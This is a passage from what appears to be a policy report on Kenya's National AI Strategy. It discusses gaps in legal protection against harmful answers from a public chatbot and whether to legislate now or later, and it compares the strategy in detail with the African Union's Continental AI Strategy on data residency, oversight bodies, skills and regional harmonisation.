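| Personal data | Stronger data residency rules (2.1.4) and controls on access (2.1.5) | Data Protection Act, with extra limits on the use of health data |
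| After a harmful answer | AI complaints and redress mechanism (7.1.4) | General complaint to the Ombudsman, complaint to the Data Protection Commissioner if the problem concerns data, or a court case |

The largest difference is in testing. Current law protects the information a woman gives the chatbot much better than it protects her from a wrong answer. As Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) confirms, Kenya still has no dedicated AI law in force, so no such law requires the ministry to check the chatbot's accuracy in each language. The existing right to avoid solely automated decisions probably wouldn't help her, because a chatbot that only provides information makes no decision about her.

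The full set of provisions would still leave gaps. The government hasn't specified who would review the ethical assessment, whether a bad result would stop the launch, or who would be liable for harm. Nyamu's bill would have filled some of these gaps by classing the chatbot as high-risk, having the Commissioner review the ministry's assessment, and listing the system on a public register.

### Whether to wait before legislating

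The main argument for starting with soft regulation is that early law could damage a small industry. The government wants to leave room for innovation while the technology changes, and some of the focus groups warned it about overregulation. The Senate committee also argued that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would push local developers out of the market. Ngugi considers this a fair concern, because Kenya's AI sector is mostly start-ups that adapt open-source tools, with thin margins and little access to capital. Guidance is also easier to correct than an Act, and the flaws in Nyamu's bill show how easily a broad law can cover harmless products.

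Critics of waiting say AI could do harm in the meantime. iAfrica reports that petitioners told the High Court that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens rights to privacy and equality, and that the court issued an order in response on 6 February 2026. Monyango, in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, argues that institutions must remain accountable when AI influences hiring, lending and insurance. Kihaki, in *MPs challenged to push for stronger oversight*, reports a call for Parliament to supervise the spread of AI more closely and protect citizens' rights. Ngugi sympathises with the committee but also accepts that there is a legal gap.

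Kenya has no AI Act and, as far as is publicly known, has not finished the standards and AI sandboxes that were supposed to come before one. This weakens the case for waiting to legislate, because companies get little guidance and the government learns little that it could use to write a better law.

Concern for start-ups is also a poor reason to delay imposing duties on the state. Without waiting for an AI Act, the government could require its ministries to assess AI systems before using them and ask the Ombudsman to take AI complaints. Neither step would cost small companies much. Banks, insurers and large employers are a harder case, but they can afford more compliance than start-ups, and their decisions can do serious harm. A short law covering those decisions would probably be a better next step than Nyamu's bill or waiting indefinitely.

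## How the strategy compares with the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

Kenya launched its strategy eight months after ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024; "the Continental Strategy"), a common plan for the union's 55 member states. The two plans agree on most of what a government should do about AI. The main disagreement is that the African Union wants countries to share data, computing power and markets across borders, while Kenya wants to keep more of its data at home and buy more from its own firms.

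### What the African Union adopted

The African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the Continental Strategy in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. It is a policy document rather than a treaty, so it does not legally bind Kenya. Akana and King'ori describe it in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* as a guide for countries writing national rules. The African Union gives member states "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for putting it into practice.

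The executive summary of the African Union's strategy lists five focus areas: benefits, risks, capabilities, cooperation and investment. A later chapter adds governance as a sixth. These contain 15 action areas, which range from regulation and technical standards to start-ups, media literacy and Africa's part in global negotiations.

The African Union's strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025–2026, the African Union and its members were to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies and raise money. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects begins in 2028.

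The African Union makes five main requests of member states:

- write a national AI strategy and create bodies to govern AI
- train AI specialists and keep them in Africa
- declare AI a national priority and raise money at home
- support start-ups and young people's digital skills
- develop flexible rules for the safety and security of advanced AI systems

Kenya has met the first half of the first request. In July 2024 the African Union counted only six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal) and listed Kenya among the countries that dealt with AI alongside technologies such as blockchain. Kenya's strategy includes projects that at least partly address the other requests. It matches the last request least closely, because its safety projects don't distinguish advanced systems from other AI.

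### The two plans side by side

| Topic | Continental Strategy | Kenya's strategy | Kenya's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Inclusive development, with Africa as a global player in AI | Regional leadership and net exports of AI | Goes further |
| Structure | 15 action areas | 7 goals, 87 projects | Follows, in more detail |
| Risks named | Bias, job losses, disinformation, harm to culture, existential risks (in one phrase) | Most of the same, without existential risks | Mostly follows |
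| Oversight bodies | National councils and independent oversight institutions | Safety institute and complaints route, no council | Follows in part |
| Standards and testing | Technical standards; validation of AI for education; assessments of harm to vulnerable groups | Standards, safety audits and conformity assessment for AI in general | Goes further |
| Data | More sharing between African countries | Stronger data residency and controlled flows | Pulls the other way |
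| Computing power | Green data centres and shared computing | Three data centres and a chip factory | Goes further |
| Skills | Teaching at all levels, retraining for jobs at risk | Teaching at all levels, recruitment abroad | Follows, but silent on retraining |
| Languages and culture | AI in African languages, protection of indigenous knowledge | Local-language uses, but no project devoted to languages | Follows in part |
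| Gender | Support for women-led AI firms, checks for harm to women | Inclusion framework, share of women as an indicator | Follows |
| Children | Child-protection law updated for AI | AI lessons in schools | Silent on protection |
| Military and security uses | Expert group on peace and security | Security as a priority sector for AI | Silent on military uses |
| Funding | African money first, plus a regional fund; no amounts | National innovation fund; no amount | Follows |
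| Deadlines | Two phases and a 2027 review | A handful of project deadlines | Less specific |

Kenya could have some difficulty meeting the expectation in the last row. The African Union expects members to evaluate their own progress, with information on budgets, funding and specific targets, and Kenya's project tables lack most of this information.

### Where Kenya goes further

The two strategies differ most clearly on Kenya's proposed national chip factory. The African Union's strategy mentions semiconductors only as a possible niche for private chip design firms. A design firm needs skilled engineers and software, but it can pay a foreign factory to make its chips. This is a much cheaper way into the industry than building a national factory, and Kenya could adopt it without giving up its aim of developing local expertise.

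Kenya also goes further than the African Union by aiming to be a net exporter of AI, selling more AI products and services abroad than it buys. The African Union wants the continent to compete in the global market but sets no goal for the balance of trade. Kenya's goal is hard to assess because the government gives no figure for current AI imports or exports and plans to count only chip exports. Kenya also has rivals, including Rwanda, whose policy aims to make it "Africa's AI lab". The two can't both be the continent's leading hub, though they could specialise in different industries.

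Kenya has promised a national AI safety institute, which the African Union doesn't ask of each country. The African Union wants one centre of excellence on AI safety and security to study risks to political systems and critical infrastructure across the continent. It also wants independent national institutions that enforce standards and give people redress. Kenya has so far been vague about creating such an institution, though its safety institute could become one if Parliament gave it the necessary powers.

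### What Kenya leaves out

The most serious omission from Kenya's strategy is help for workers. The African Union calls for retraining where AI puts jobs at risk, national policies on changes in the labour market, and AI courses for school dropouts. None of Kenya's projects offers comparable help.

The African Union also proposes public registers of AI systems in use, which would list whom each system may affect, what incidents it has caused and how to complain. A register would be a cheap addition to Kenya's planned complaints route, because people need to know a system exists before they can complain about it.

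The African Union warns that an AI system could help start a conflict by wrongly predicting one, as each side responds to the other's preparations. It wants an expert group to study AI's effects on peace and security. Kenya's strategy does not cover autonomous weapons or military decisions, although an officer from the Ministry of Defence sat on the working group.

The African Union's strategy pays a little more attention to extreme risks than Kenya's does. It calls for the African Union Commission, the union's executive body, to lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but includes no project for this. It also proposes, more concretely, a regional ethics board to review plans for new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. The board would probably have little influence over the most capable models, because companies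 outside Africa build them and would have no obvious reason to submit their plans.

### Kenya's account of the Continental Strategy

Kenya's National AI Strategy summarises the Continental Strategy, but the summary is partly wrong. It lists industry codes of conduct, certification bodies, testing before deployment and national AI councils as African Union recommendations.

Only the councils appear in the adopted text as Kenya describes them. The African Union mentions codes of conduct once, in general terms. It wants technical standards but does not propose certification bodies. Its provisions on testing match Kenya's description only partly. It recommends validating AI systems before schools use them, and assessing whether a system harms women and other vulnerable groups before and after launch. It also lists the approval of medical AI as a possible gap in national law. But it doesn't propose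 that regulators test and approve AI systems in general.

The summary fits an earlier document much better. Legal 500's *AI regulation and policy in Africa* describes a draft policy that AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, published on 29 February 2024. It recommended the same four items: industry codes, certification bodies, oversight of AI testing and national councils. *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa* (Asiegbu and Okolo, 2024) also describes the agency's draft as a framework for national regulation. The draft is probably the agency's white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*.

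Most likely, Kenya's drafters summarised the draft, or someone's account of it, but used the name of the strategy that ministers adopted less than five months later. The confusion is understandable because two parts of the African Union were working on AI policy at about the same time.

Because of this mistake, a reader who trusted the summary would think that Kenya's conformity assessments carry out an African Union recommendation, when they go somewhat beyond the text the Union adopted.

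Both the draft and the adopted text of the African Union's strategy call for AI councils. The Government of Kenya reports this recommendation correctly, but its 13 governance projects don't include a council. Egypt already has a National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* presents as part of a centralised approach. Kenya's Cabinet committee on AI, set up in June 2026, could do some of the same coordination, but it is made up of ministers, while the African Union wants councils that include all interested groups.

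### National data control and a shared market

The African Union wants member states to share data across borders, build regional data pools and agree on a common instrument for data transfers. It sees compatible data systems as important to an African digital single market, in which companies could sell digital services across the continent as easily as at home.

African countries have a strong economic reason to share computing power, because few could afford enough for advanced research on their own. In 2023 Africa had fewer than 100 of the world's 5,364 larger data centres, or 1.8%. The African Union lists data sovereignty rules as one reason African researchers find it difficult to use computers abroad.

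Kenya's plans for stronger data residency and controlled cross-border flows would add to those rules. The African Union shares some of Kenya's concerns about foreign control of data. It expects national data policies to address data residency, refers to "regulated data flows" and wants Africa to have sovereign AI capabilities. The two positions are compatible in principle, but compatibility in practice will largely depend on which data Kenya restricts.

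Rules that keep data within national borders could make it harder to train AI models on data from several countries. For example, a company might want to train a Swahili speech recogniser on recordings from Kenya and Tanzania. If each country required its citizens' recordings to stay on local servers, the company couldn't gather them in one place. It could train the model in both countries and combine the results, but that would be more complicated and would require enough computing power in each.

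The two strategies also use "local" differently in their "local first" principles. For the African Union, it means African solutions to African problems. Kenya plans to favour locally developed AI in government purchasing, and there "local" appears to mean Kenyan. If Uganda and Tanzania copied that rule, Kenyan firms would lose government customers in both countries, which would hurt Kenya's plans to export AI.

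Three of Kenya's projects soften the conflict:

- **East African law (5.3.2).** Kenya would harmonise data, tax and cybersecurity laws across East Africa to allow secure transfers between countries. This is the most important of the three, because it deals directly with data.
- **Free trade (1.4.3).** Kenya would use the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to create a single African market, to support manufacturing. The project is about hardware, so it would do little for data or software.
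- **Standards (5.4.2).** Kenya would cooperate with other countries to align AI standards. This could spare companies from repeating the same tests in each country, but the indicator counts partnerships rather than standards agreed.

The Government of Kenya also wants regional and global markets for Kenyan AI products (3.3.1). Together these projects do more to give Kenya access to other countries' markets than to open its own.

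Regional data residency would probably be the best compromise. Kenya could let companies store most data in any East African country whose law protected it equally well, and require only the most sensitive records, such as those on security, to stay in Kenya. It could also treat East African suppliers as local in public procurement if their governments did the same for Kenyan firms. The main drawback is that Kenya would have to rely on its neighbours to enforce their laws, and it could not easily stop another government from demanding access to data stored abroad.

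### East African harmonisation and continental progress

East Africa has some foundations for common rules. According to the Government of Kenya, members of the East African Community, a regional bloc that includes Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, already have frameworks for data sharing and data protection in areas such as trade, health and finance. But the strategy gives the Community and the African Union the same "keep informed" status as regulators, which is strange because Kenya would have to harmonise its laws through these two organisations.

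The East African Community has since turned to AI, and its ministers were considering a draft regional strategy in November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). If they adopt it, the strategy would be a natural place to settle the rules on data transfers, though national laws would still have to change afterwards.

Kenya also belongs to the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a bloc of 21 countries. *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that COMESA began national consultations on an AI strategy in July 2026, starting with Kenya and Zambia. COMESA also wants to harmonise policies, standards and regulations. The overlap is a risk for Kenya because the two blocs have different members. Tanzania, for example, belongs to the East African Community but not to COMESA.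 If the blocs chose different rules, Kenyan companies could face two sets of requirements.

Progress is harder to judge at continental level, where it is unclear how much the African Union has done to create an AI advisory board and designate centres of excellence, both due by the end of 2026. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a May database entry, confirms that the African Union adopted its strategy with a 2025–2030 timetable. AUDA-NEPAD has produced a separate plan for the same years, *AI Roadmap for Africa*, so the African Union again has two bodies planning for AI.

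The African Union wants a larger voice in global governance, and it gained a new forum in July 2026, when the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Spiniello (2026) explains in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that the meeting was meant to widen a discussion in which countries with less AI capacity have had little influence.

Kenya has contributed to the continental plan most clearly by publishing its national strategy within the first phase. There is no clear public evidence that Kenya has taken part in the African Union's own follow-up work. The 2027 review should show how far Kenya and the other members have progressed.
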